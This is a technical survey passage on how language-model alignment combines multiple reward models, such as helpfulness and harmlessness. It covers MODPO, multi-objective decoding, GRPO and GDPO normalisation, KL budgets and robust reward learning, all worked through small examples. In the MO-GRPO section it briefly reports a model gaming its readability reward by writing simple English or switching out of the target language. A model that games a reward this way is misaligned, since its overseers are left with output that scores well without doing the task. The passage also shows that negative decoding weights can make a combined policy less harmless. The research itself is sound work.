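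In that paper's own replication on LLaMA-2-7B, an old and small model, changing the weights hardly changed the trade-off between humour and helpfulness or between harmlessness and helpfulness, even after rescaling. A weight can change a label only if each of the two sampled responses is better on a different dimension, and the paper points out that the starting model has to produce such pairs. *MO-GRPO* (2025) nevertheless treats mismatched scales as the main failure mode when the objectives are meant to count equally.

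### Rankings leave the winner open

Lowering response B's score from 0.9 to 0.1 on both dimensions changes no ranking, so error-free comparisons can't distinguish the two sets of scores. But B's total falls from 1.8 to 0.2 while A and C stay at 1.0, so B goes from being the trained policy's most likely response to its least likely. Rescaling each dimension to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, because both sets of scores already span that range.

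Suppose one prompt has finitely many responses, ranked without ties on each dimension, and fix any positive weights. Then for each Pareto-optimal response, some scores that agree with all the rankings give that response the highest weighted total.

The proof sets the score of y* to 0 on every dimension. On each dimension, responses ranked above y* get scores between 0 and 1, and responses ranked below it get scores of −M or less, in the order that the ranking requires. The total for y* is then 0. Every other response ranks below y* on at least one dimension j, since otherwise it would dominate y*. It loses at least w_j M on that dimension and gains less than Σ w_k on the rest. If M is at least Σ w_k divided by the smallest weight, every other total is negative, so y* has the highest total.

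For example, if the helpfulness scores of A, B and C are 0, −2 and −3 and their harmlessness scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, then equal weights of 1 give totals of 0, −1.5 and −2, and A wins. For any fixed β, multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant brings A's probability arbitrarily close to 100% without changing the rankings.

A dominated response can never win, because the response that dominates it has a higher total under every set of scores that fits the rankings. A developer who has only rankings can therefore narrow the winner down to the Pareto-optimal responses, but choosing positive weights does not rule out any of those.

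### Rewards learned from good behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, assuming the expert acts well. If the expert is perfectly optimal, their behaviour reveals even less about the reward than a ranking would. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. For a single response to a prompt, the expert's choice shows which response is best but not how the others rank.

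An expert in helpfulness would always answer the drain prompt with A, and an expert in harmlessness would always answer with C. These choices are consistent with B scoring 0.9, 0.1 or −50 on both dimensions. The ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who wants to imitate one expert, because every reward that fits that expert's choices has the same best response. But if the developer adds the two rewards, B could be the best response or the worst, depending on its scores.

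*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which no method of combining the experts' policies can reliably find the best response. There are four possible responses and two rewards. The first response has rewards of 1 and −1, and the second has −1 and 1. Of the third and fourth, one has 1/2 on both rewards and the other has 0 on both. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the expert trained on the first reward always gives the first response, and the expert trained on the second reward always gives the second. Under equal weights, the best response is the one with 1/2 on both rewards, but the experts' policies are the same whether that is the third or the fourth. A method that uses only those policies must therefore fail in at least one of the two cases.

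Imperfect experts reveal more about their reward than perfect ones do. Skalse and colleagues show that two ambiguities remain if the expert chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's advantage over the alternatives, and the developer knows how noisy the expert is. One is potential shaping. The other concerns actions with random outcomes, such as a tool call that may fail, where the data determine only the action's average reward. Weighted sums preserve averages, so this ambiguity is harmless if the developer trains the agent in the environment where the expert acted. If the tool fails more often in a new environment, the learned reward can give the tool call any average value.

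### Combining policies in place of rewards

A KL-regularised policy also preserves the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so policies that each maximise one reward can be combined into the policy for a weighted sum.

Suppose a developer trains one specialist π_k for each dimension, with the same reference policy and the same β, and that training reaches the optimum. Then π_k(y|x) is π_ref(y|x) exp(r_k(x, y)/β) divided by a constant for each prompt. Raise each specialist's probability to the power w_k, with the weights summing to 1, and multiply:

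Π π_k(y|x)^(w_k) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ w_k r_k(x, y)/β).

The powers of π_ref combine into π_ref itself because the weights sum to 1. Rescaling the probabilities removes the constants, which leaves the policy for the weighted sum. In *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) state the same identity, with the shared reference policy and β as explicit conditions.

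This applies to the drain example once the two weights and β are each changed from 1 to 1/2, which leaves the target policy unchanged.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Harmlessness specialist | 7% | 42% | 51% |
| Weighted product | 24% | 53% | 24% |
| Plain average of the specialists | 29% | 42% | 29% |

The plain average is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which specialist answers, so B keeps the 42% that both specialists give it. The product raises B to 53% because a response gets a high probability only if no specialist gives it a low one.

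### Training with a margin: MODPO

Zhou and colleagues use the same relation between rewards and policies in multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which trains a single policy for a chosen set of weights. Suppose a developer has comparisons on helpfulness, dimension 1, and a finished reward model r_2 for harmlessness. If π is the optimal policy for w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2, then

w_1 r_1 = β log(π/π_ref) − w_2 r_2 + β log Z(x).

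Now divide by w_1 and take the difference between two responses to the same prompt, written Δ. The term with Z(x) cancels, leaving

Δr_1 = (β/w_1) Δlog(π/π_ref) − (w_2/w_1) Δr_2.

MODPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry loss for the helpfulness comparisons and trains π to minimise that loss. The term with Δr_2, called the margin, makes harmlessness affect the trained policy even though the labels concern only helpfulness.

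In the drain example, again with weights and β of 1/2, raters prefer A (the full instructions) to C (the refusal) for helpfulness 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The harmlessness gap is −1. The equation becomes 1 = Δlog(π/π_ref) + 1, so the loss is lowest when A and C remain equally likely. If the harmlessness reward model had three times the scale, with the same helpfulness labels and weights, the equation would be 1 = Δlog(π/π_ref) + 3, and the policy would learn to refuse 7.4 times as often as it gives the full instructions.

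Zhou and colleagues prove that whatever function one subtracts as the margin, some policy still represents each class of equivalent helpfulness rewards. They also use the harmlessness of shifts to handle the case where a developer has reward models but no comparisons on any dimension. The developer can use random labels, because these correspond to a reward that is equal for all responses to a prompt, and every real objective then enters through the margin.

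The MODPO experiments used 7-billion-parameter models of the LLaMA generation and are now mainly of historical interest. The safety alignment experiments used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, with one model trained for each of six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. When the labels came from reward models, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily learns to refuse. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning.

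In answering questions from a given text, MODPO beat reinforcement learning at similar KL divergence and took 9.4 GPU hours instead of 34.0. The rewards in this task had very different units. The relevance and factuality rewards gave +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, depending on whether it contained an error, while the overall preference reward was a continuous score fitted to comparisons. Zhou and colleagues suggest that mixing discrete and continuous rewards made the gradients noisier for reinforcement learning. The difference in units also makes the weights hard to interpret, since a weight of 0.4 on overall preference has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how many factual errors equal one unit of the preference score.

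These experiments could not have detected a wrong scale because they compared whole trade-off curves, each traced by training at several weights. If every helpfulness score is three times too large on every prompt, training with w = 1/4 on helpfulness and 1 − w = 3/4 on the other dimension gives both the same effective weight. The balanced policy is still on the curve, but at w = 1/4 instead of w = 1/2. A developer can tolerate this error when choosing among many trained policies by examining their behaviour, but not when choosing the weights in advance because they seem fair. Examining behaviour does not correct a scale that varies by prompt.

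*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) still uses MODPO, training a separate model for each weight on helpfulness comparisons, with a second objective in the margin. It describes each model as lying at a known point on the trade-off, but that point is known only in the units of the margin reward model used. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) raises a different objection, reporting an example where MODPO and several related methods fail to reach the Pareto front. It attributes the failure to collapsing several objectives into one signal, so using common units would not resolve this objection.

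### Combining specialists while generating

MODPO requires a new training run for each set of weights. Shi and colleagues avoid this with multi-objective decoding, which trains one specialist per dimension and combines them whenever the model writes a response. At each step, the method takes each specialist's probability for every possible next token, raises it to the power of that specialist's weight w_k, multiplies the results across specialists and picks the token with the highest product. This is equivalent to picking the token with the highest weighted sum of the specialists' logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. Users can change the weights without further training, but all the specialists have to run at once.

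Shi and colleagues tested multi-objective decoding on models from the LLaMA-2 period. The main baseline was rewarded soups, which averages the specialists' parameters into one model. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more overall reward than rewarded soups. In a summarisation task, it also generally did better than reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, but it did worse at balancing harmlessness with humour. On BeaverTails, it did slightly worse than MODPO.

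The method accepts negative weights, as long as the weights sum to 1. The helpfulness specialist alone had an average harmlessness reward of −8.26. Giving the helpfulness specialist a weight of 5 and the harmlessness specialist a weight of −4 lowered the average harmlessness reward to −14.88. A policy trained to be harmless contains enough information about the reward gaps for someone to make the combined policy less harmless by giving it a negative weight.

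One experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter model trained to code by imitation with two 13-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, one for safety and the other for general quality. With nearly equal weights, the combination solved 22% of the coding problems, less than the 26% that the weakest of the three models solved alone. With weights of 0.75 for the coding model, 0.10 for safety and 0.15 for general quality, it solved 45%, more than the 42% that the coding model solved alone. Models that differ in size and training could interfere with each other for many reasons. One possible reason is that they have no common β, so equal weights don't necessarily give them equal influence.

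### Specialists with different KL coefficients

If specialist k was the product of training with its own coefficient β_k, the weighted product becomes

Π π_k(y|x)^(w_k) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ (w_k/β_k) r_k(x, y)).

The specialist with the smaller coefficient has moved further from the reference policy, so it has more influence. In the drain example, training the helpfulness specialist with β_1 = 1/6 and the harmlessness specialist with β_2 = 1/2 gives 34%, 62% and 5%, the same as tripling the helpfulness scores. If the reward models also have unknown scales, the influence of dimension k is proportional to w_k a_k/β_k.

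A developer who knows the coefficients can correct for them. They can obtain the policy for Σ w_k r_k with a coefficient β by giving specialist k the exponent v_k = w_k β_k/β and giving the reference policy whatever exponent makes the total 1. In the example, the exponents are 1/6 for helpfulness, 1/2 for harmlessness and 1/3 for the reference policy, and the probabilities return to 24%, 53% and 24%. Shi and colleagues give the version for a single policy, which raises π/π_ref to the power β/β' and multiplies the result by π_ref. An earlier method called DeRa uses this version to change the coefficient from β to β' after training.

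This correction does not change the factors a_k. It also assumes that each specialist reached the optimum for its stated coefficient. A training run that stops early may end up close to the optimum for a larger β than the one in its settings, and the weights then give more influence to whichever specialist trained longest. Shi and colleagues bound the effect of imperfect training. If no log-probability is off by more than L, and the KL divergence from the reference policy to each actual and ideal specialist is at most C, the loss in the training objective is at most 2e^C L.

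### From whole responses to single tokens

The product formula applies to whole responses, but practical decoders combine probabilities one token at a time. Kurennoy and colleagues show that these methods can give different results even when every specialist is exactly optimal. In their example, two equally weighted specialists generate two-token responses. Both start with token 0 with probability 3/8 and token 1 with probability 5/8. After token 0, both assign equal probability to two continuations, but after token 1, each assigns 90% to a different continuation.

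For whole responses, the specialists' disagreement after a first token of 1 should reduce that branch's weight. Its weight in the product is 5/8 × 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 3/8, the same as for the other branch, so the correct policy starts with each token half the time. A token-by-token decoder doesn't account for the later disagreement, so it picks token 1, which both specialists favour, with probability 5/8.

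Their remedy is to generate several responses token by token and record a number ρ for each, which is lower the more the specialists disagreed during generation. The procedure, a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, starts from the first response and moves to each new one with probability ρ_new/ρ_old, or with certainty if ρ_new is larger. One such step reduces the 5/8 in the example to 17/32. In small test problems where they could calculate every probability, the first step removed about 70–95% of the KL divergence from the correct policy.

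Longer responses require many more candidates. If a response consists of N independent repetitions of the two-token example, the number needed grows roughly as e^(0.032N), which is 25 for 100 repetitions and about 16,000 for 300. No rule for choosing among the candidates can avoid this, because a rule can only return a response that the decoder generated.

*MAVIS* (2025) also treats exact combination over whole responses as infeasible. For each objective, it learns to estimate how well a partial response will turn out, and it uses these estimates to adjust the reference policy's next-token probabilities. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) extends the idea of combining specialists to diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise in many small steps.

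### Whether mixing policies avoids the scale problem

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in scale and calibration between rewards make their weights an unreliable way to control trade-offs. Its method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward and one more policy on responses that fail on any of the rewards. It then adds the reward policies' logits, weighted by α_k, and subtracts the failure policy's logits. The policies share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix.

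In tests on science questions, rewards for correct answers and for correct formatting competed. PRISM's overall score was higher than the best alternative's by 17.8 points on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-3B. Much of the 17.8-point gain came from formatting. On the harder of the two question sets, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B followed the format 81% of the time with PRISM and at most 28% with the alternatives, while its accuracy was 33% compared with 31%. Separate policies may well reduce interference between objectives during training, the other problem Liang and colleagues set out to solve.

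Combining policies instead of rewards doesn't remove the scale from the formula. In Liang and colleagues' derivation, the policy for reward R_k is proportional to μ exp(ηR_k), where μ is the policy before the update and η sets the size of the step. Combining these policies with weights α_k puts Σ α_k R_k back into the exponent, so tripling one reward still triples its influence. Liang and colleagues do, however, standardise each reward across a group of sampled responses before training on it. This standardisation cancels any constant scale, and it would do the same if they added the standardised rewards instead.

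## Putting reward models in comparable units

Standardising a reward, as in PRISM, replaces its original unit with one standard deviation of the original scores among some set of responses. Other ways of removing an unknown scale also introduce a new unit. A developer who then adds the rewards with equal weights assumes that one new unit of helpfulness is worth one new unit of harmlessness.

### Subtracting a reference response

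A developer can pick a reference response y₀ for each prompt and replace r_k(x, y) with r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y₀). This removes the prompt-dependent shift, so a score of zero means "as good as the reference response". Comparing the new scores across prompts assumes that the reference responses are all equally good. If the reference response for a prompt is poor, the other scores for that prompt will be too high.

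None of this affects a policy trained on a weighted sum, because shifts cancel there and the subtraction doesn't change the scale.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

To standardise over a dataset, a developer scores a large collection of responses with each reward model and divides each model's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose the underlying quality u_k has standard deviation v_k in the units that matter to the developer. Leaving out the shifts, the reward model's scores have standard deviation a_k v_k, so the division turns the effective weight w_k a_k into

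w_k a_k / (a_k v_k) = w_k / v_k.

The division cancels the unknown scale, but it makes the weight depend on how much the responses in the collection differ. Equal weights are right only if a typical difference in helpfulness matters as much as a typical difference in harmlessness. That is a value judgement, which the separate comparisons neither support nor contradict. If the responses hardly differ in harmlessness, v_k is small, and the division makes these slight differences count as much as large differences in helpfulness. Conversely, a dimension loses weight when responses differ greatly on it, perhaps because some of them are dangerous.

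Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg. Response D explains the timing and the cooling, response E gives only a boiling time, and response F refers the user to a cookbook. Their helpfulness scores are 2, 1 and 0, so raters judging helpfulness choose D over F 88% of the time. Their harmlessness scores are 0, 0.05 and 0.1, so raters judging harmlessness choose F over D 52.5% of the time. The table shows the trained policy on this prompt and on the drain prompt. Both weights and β are set to 1, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

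| Division | D (full answer) | E (time only) | F (no answer) | A (full instructions) | B (with warnings) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 25% | 10% | 24% | 53% | 24% |
| By each prompt's standard deviation | 33% | 33% | 33% | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| By the standard deviation over both prompts | 76% | 19% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 25% |

On the egg prompt, the standard deviations are 0.82 for helpfulness and 0.041 for harmlessness, so dividing by them raises the weight of harmlessness twentyfold relative to helpfulness. The three totals become equal, and training no longer teaches the model to answer the question. We can't tell from the scores whether the harmlessness gaps are small because the responses really are about equally safe, which would make the reweighting a mistake, or because raters overlooked a serious danger, which would make it a change in the right direction.

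Dividing each reward by a single standard deviation for both prompts (0.66 for helpfulness and 0.32 for harmlessness, after subtracting each prompt's mean) avoids the problem on the egg prompt. But on the drain prompt, it makes the refusal five times as likely as the full instructions, although the two were equally likely before. This happens because including the egg prompt lowers the standard deviation of harmlessness relative to that of helpfulness, which gives harmlessness more weight on every prompt. A developer who standardises over a dataset therefore sets the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness partly by choosing its prompts.

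Subtracting each prompt's mean first is essential. Otherwise the standard deviation includes the variation in c_k(x) between prompts, which the comparisons do not determine, and the dimension whose c_k(x) varies most gets too little weight. For example, adding 5 to every harmlessness score on the egg prompt would raise the uncentred standard deviation of harmlessness from 0.43 to 2.23 and cut its weight by a factor of five.

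Dividing each reward by its standard deviation on each prompt also cancels a scale that varies between prompts, but this is appropriate only if every dimension is equally at stake on every prompt. The true standard deviation is unknown in practice, so developers estimate it from a group of responses sampled from the model in training. The weights therefore depend on which responses are sampled and on the current state of the policy. Once the model has become almost uniformly harmless, the standard deviation of harmlessness is small, and the few remaining differences get a large weight.

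### Normalising before or after the sum

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, builds this division into training. It samples a group of responses for each prompt, then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. When there are several rewards, practitioners usually add them first and then standardise the sum.

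Standardising the sum divides all the rewards by the same number, so their differences in scale remain. *MO-GRPO* proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence.

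MO-GRPO, the paper's proposed method, and GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, standardise each reward within the group before adding them. Both correlations become 0.71, and multiplying either reward by a positive constant no longer has any effect. GDPO then standardises the advantages over the whole training batch, which stops them from growing with the number of rewards and doesn't alter the balance between dimensions.

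The experiments in *MO-GRPO* show that training can improve a reward that varies more at the expense of one that varies less. One task was to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. Training the small model Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing simple English. A separate language model acting as judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the MO-GRPO model's.

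A loophole in the reward accounted for part of this. In the same experiment with Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. A large penalty for writing in another language reduced these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%. The judge then preferred the two models to the untrained one at similar rates, 71.5% and 74.0%.

The experimenters also tried fixed statistics, estimating each reward's mean and variance once on an older translation dataset. The model still did not exploit readability, and it did only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. The experimenters conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than standardising within each group, but they warn that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make learning with fixed numbers unstable.

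Another experiment in the paper shows the effect of this value judgement. It combined a learned quality reward, which tends to favour long answers, with a reward for matching the length of a reference text. For the model Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO raised the quality reward from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. *MO-GRPO* treats this as the correct outcome because both rewards matter, but a developer who cares mainly about quality would prefer the GRPO model. *MO-GRPO* acknowledges that equal weighting can be a problem when priorities differ, for example between safety and style.

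Liu and colleagues also object that standardising the sum loses information. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the first response earns neither reward. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both, whereas GDPO's advantages before the batch step become −1.41 and 1.41 if it earns both.

GDPO also makes distinctions that a developer may not want. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that responses with the same weighted sum can receive different advantages under this kind of normalisation, and treats the difference as useful information. Suppose one of four responses earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and one earns neither. The first three each total 1, but GDPO gives an advantage of 0.63 to the response with the rarer reward and 0.37 to each of the other two.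 A developer who wants the model to learn rare qualities may welcome this, but if the aim is the sum, the difference is an error because the three responses are equally good.

GDPO also does not always separate responses with equal totals. If two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, the two standardised rewards are exact opposites. With equal weights, they cancel for every response, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case.

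In their tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues used a correctness reward that ranged from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B five times with each method and tested it on a standard set of tool-calling tasks.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
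| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The zero is surprising because GRPO gives the two rewards the same relative weights within a group whether or not it divides by the group's standard deviation. A likely explanation is that in some groups all the responses are equally correct and differ only in format. Division scales the small format differences in those groups up to the size of the correctness differences in other groups. Without division, groups in which correctness varies by several points dominate the training signal.

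The same enlargement can do serious damage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that take many steps and rarely succeed, trained with a small extra reward on top of the reward for success. When every attempt in a group fails, only the extra reward varies, and division gives it as much influence as success would have, however small its weight. In these experiments, the division was the only difference between catastrophic training runs and benign ones. Enlarging a reward that hardly varies helped with tool calling, where the developers wanted the format followed, but did harm where the extra reward was only meant as a hint.

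Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies noise. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), a lower bound on the noise in each update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound, other things being equal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than prompts on which the model succeeds half the time. If one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 times what it would be if eight were correct.

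A common safeguard is to add a small constant ε to the standard deviation before dividing. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this with GDPO for rewards that are nearly constant within a group. With ε = 0.1 in the egg example, D's total is 2.18 and F's is 0.71, so the full answer wins again. But choosing an ε large enough to do this means deciding which differences are negligible, and the developer can decide that only in known units. If every harmlessness score were multiplied by 100, the same ε would be too small to help.

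Comparable units also don't make objectives equally easy to learn. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematical problems within a length limit. With either method, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition exam by at most 1.3 percentage points. Changing the weights had a steadier effect when a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct, but the total reward was then no longer a weighted sum of the original rewards. With GDPO, this rule raised accuracy on the exam from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

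### Separate KL budgets

Instead of rescaling rewards, a developer can limit how far each one may move the policy. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, developed this method, called MO-MPO, for robotics. For each objective k, let Q_k(s, a) be the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. The method finds the action distribution q_k that raises Q_k the most while its average KL divergence from the current policy stays within a budget ε_k. The solution is

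q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(Q_k(s, a)/η_k),

where the budget determines η_k. The method then fits one new policy to all the distributions q_k and repeats the process. If someone multiplies a reward by 20, η_k also becomes 20 times as large and q_k stays the same.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on a bandit, a single-decision problem in which an agent chooses one of three actions and receives two rewards. They compared MO-MPO with training on a weighted sum of the rewards under three sets of priorities.

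| Priority | Weights | Budgets | Weighted sum, original rewards | Weighted sum, first reward × 20 | MO-MPO, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.01 | Up | Right | Up |
| First reward | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.002 | Right | Right | Right |
| Second reward | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.002, 0.01 | Left | Right | Left |

After the multiplication, the weighted sum led to the best action for the first reward even when the weights favoured the second by nine to one. A harder test used a simulated humanoid that had to run fast without wasting energy. When the experimenters multiplied the energy penalty by 10, policies trained on a weighted sum no longer ran well at any of the weights tried, but some MO-MPO policies still did.

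The budgets work much like division by a standard deviation. For a small budget, the KL divergence between q_k and the current policy is about Var(Q_k)/(2η_k²), where Var(Q_k) is the variance across actions, averaged over states. Setting this equal to ε_k gives

Q_k/η_k ≈ √(2ε_k) · Q_k/sd(Q_k), with sd(Q_k) = √Var(Q_k).

MO-MPO therefore standardises each objective over all states together and weights it by the square root of its budget. A budget five times as large gives about 2.2 times the influence.

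A developer who sets equal budgets assumes that each objective should move the policy equally far, however much is at stake. If the available actions hardly differ on an objective, it still uses its whole budget and so gets too much influence, as it does when its rewards are divided by their standard deviation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider budgets more intuitive than weights because a developer can set them without knowing the scale of the rewards. This is convenient, but a developer who knows how much one objective is worth in terms of another can't express that directly as a budget.

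### Two absolute anchors per response

All these methods take their unit from the spread of the responses. Another method could ask raters about each response on its own. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* assumes that the perceived quality of a response follows a normal distribution with mean r(x, y) and standard deviation s(x, y), both unknown. Comparisons alone do not determine the common unit of r and s.

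The paper proves that two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, are enough to determine both functions. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that perceived quality reaches each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the standard normal distribution function equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose 0 stands for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If raters judge a response at least acceptable 69% of the time and good 31% of the time, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so s = 1 and r = 0.5. If the figures for a second response are 97.7% and 2.3%, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −2, so s = 0.25 and r is still 0.5. The two responses are equally good on average, but s is smaller for the second because raters agree much more about it. The anchors thus separate a response's quality from the raters' consistency.

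The unit is now the distance between the thresholds. The proof takes the thresholds as given and assumes that they are the same for every response. Using the result to add rewards also requires assuming that the step from acceptable to good is worth as much on one dimension as on another. If the two harmlessness thresholds are close together, say "safe" and "almost entirely safe", a small real improvement counts as a full unit and harmlessness gets too much weight. Thresholds far apart in value give a dimension too little weight.

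Existing datasets rarely contain such judgements, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* constructs them from the scores of another reward model or of judges, often language models. It places the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. The constructed judgements improved the reward models on four datasets in which raters often disagree. However, the unit again depends on the spread of scores in a dataset, which involves the same value judgement as dividing by the standard deviation. Avoiding this would require thresholds that have a fixed meaning and are set independently of the responses.

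### Ratings alongside comparisons

Some datasets contain absolute ratings of each response on several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on ratings and comparisons together. A language model turns each response into a list of features f(x, y). One linear layer, w_S, computes a single score from these features for predicting comparisons, and another, W_M, predicts the ratings. Training minimises the sum of two average losses,

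−log σ(w_S · (f(x, y) − f(x, y'))) and ‖W_M f(x, y) − ratings‖²,

where y is the preferred response in a comparison. The two losses can use different prompts and responses.

The squared error fixes the zero and the unit of the predicted ratings, because a prediction that is 1 too high or twice as large as it should be fits worse. It doesn't fix the unit of the comparison score, which stays in log-odds because the two layers share features but have separate parameters. One version of the method averages the comparison score with the predicted ratings, which mixes the two units.

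Adding predicted ratings assumes that one point is worth the same on every attribute and everywhere on the scale. If raters give almost every response one of the top two marks for harmlessness, even when the differences are serious, harmlessness gets too little weight. An attribute also loses more weight the harder it is to predict, because a model trained on squared error predicts an average when it can't distinguish between responses, so its predictions vary less than the real ratings. Dividing each attribute's predictions by their standard deviation would correct both problems, but it would also give too much weight to attributes on which responses really are similar.

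Zhang and colleagues aimed to improve reward models rather than to find common units, and the improvement was large. In one test with Mistral-7B, training on 40,000 comparisons as well as ratings raised the accuracy of the averaged predicted ratings from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They also prove, under assumptions that include a positive correlation between the two kinds of data, that the average predicted rating is at least c times the comparison score minus a constant, with c ≥ 0. Neither result determines the exchange rate between attributes, because a reward model could score well on the test and satisfy the bound with one attribute's unit badly wrong.

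### When the units stay unknown

A developer who can't justify any of these units can still find out how much they matter. One check is to fit each reward model several times, with new random seeds and different parts of the data, and compare the score gaps that the fits assign to the same pairs of responses. If one fit's helpfulness gaps are consistently 1.3 times another's, the effective weight of helpfulness is uncertain by at least that factor. Splitting the data by rater is more revealing than splitting it at random, because random halves contain the same mixture of careful and careless raters. Even perfect agreement between fits wouldn't show that the unit is right, since they could all share a wrong scale.

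A second check is to multiply each reward in turn by a range of factors, retrain, and see how the policy changes. Abdolmaleki and colleagues did this in their bandit and humanoid experiments, with factors of 20 and 10. On the egg prompt, multiplying harmlessness by anything from one third to 3 leaves the probability of the full answer between 62% and 66%, so the unit of harmlessness hardly matters there. On the drain prompt, the same range moves the probability of full instructions without warnings from 37% to 5%. The range should reflect how much reward scales vary in practice. In the rotated-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, scales differed by a factor of six between people doing the same task.

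Retraining for every factor takes a lot of compute, but the formula for the optimal policy gives a first estimate of the result. If π is the trained policy, multiplying reward k by a factor b changes it to a policy proportional to π(y|x) exp((b − 1) w_k r_k(x, y)/β). A developer can therefore sample responses from π and weight them by the exponential term. The estimate is unreliable for large factors because the responses that would become common may rarely appear in the sample.

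If the policy is sensitive, the developer can look for one that performs acceptably under every reward consistent with the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of these rewards the feasible set and propose maximising performance under the least favourable reward in it. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this to judging which of two policies is better, and has guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

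For the drain prompt, suppose the developer knows only that B scores either 0.9 on both dimensions or 0.1 on both.

| Policy | Total if B scores 0.9 | Total if B scores 0.1 | Largest shortfall from the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Always B | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A or B, with equal probability | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Always answering A (or always C) gives the highest guaranteed total, while mixing in B half the time gives the smallest possible shortfall. The two criteria also respond differently to shifts in the totals that the data don't determine. Adding 5 to every total in the second case changes no comparison within the prompt, but it makes B the choice with the highest guaranteed total. Measuring the shortfall or subtracting a reference response's total avoids this.

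Both criteria still require an assumption about scale. If the feasible set contains arbitrarily large scales for both helpfulness and harmlessness, every policy has an unlimited shortfall, because no response is best on both dimensions. The developer must first limit how much the scales can differ, although a range is easier to defend than a single number.

The most useful reward for training may be one that cannot be the true reward. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, shows that training on a reward outside the feasible set can lead to better performance than training on an arbitrary one inside it. In the example, giving B a score of 0.5 on both dimensions ties all three responses, so KL-regularised training keeps the reference policy. That policy's shortfall is 0.53 under one possibility and 0.27 under the other, whereas a developer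 who picks one possibility and always gives the best response under it risks a shortfall of 0.8.

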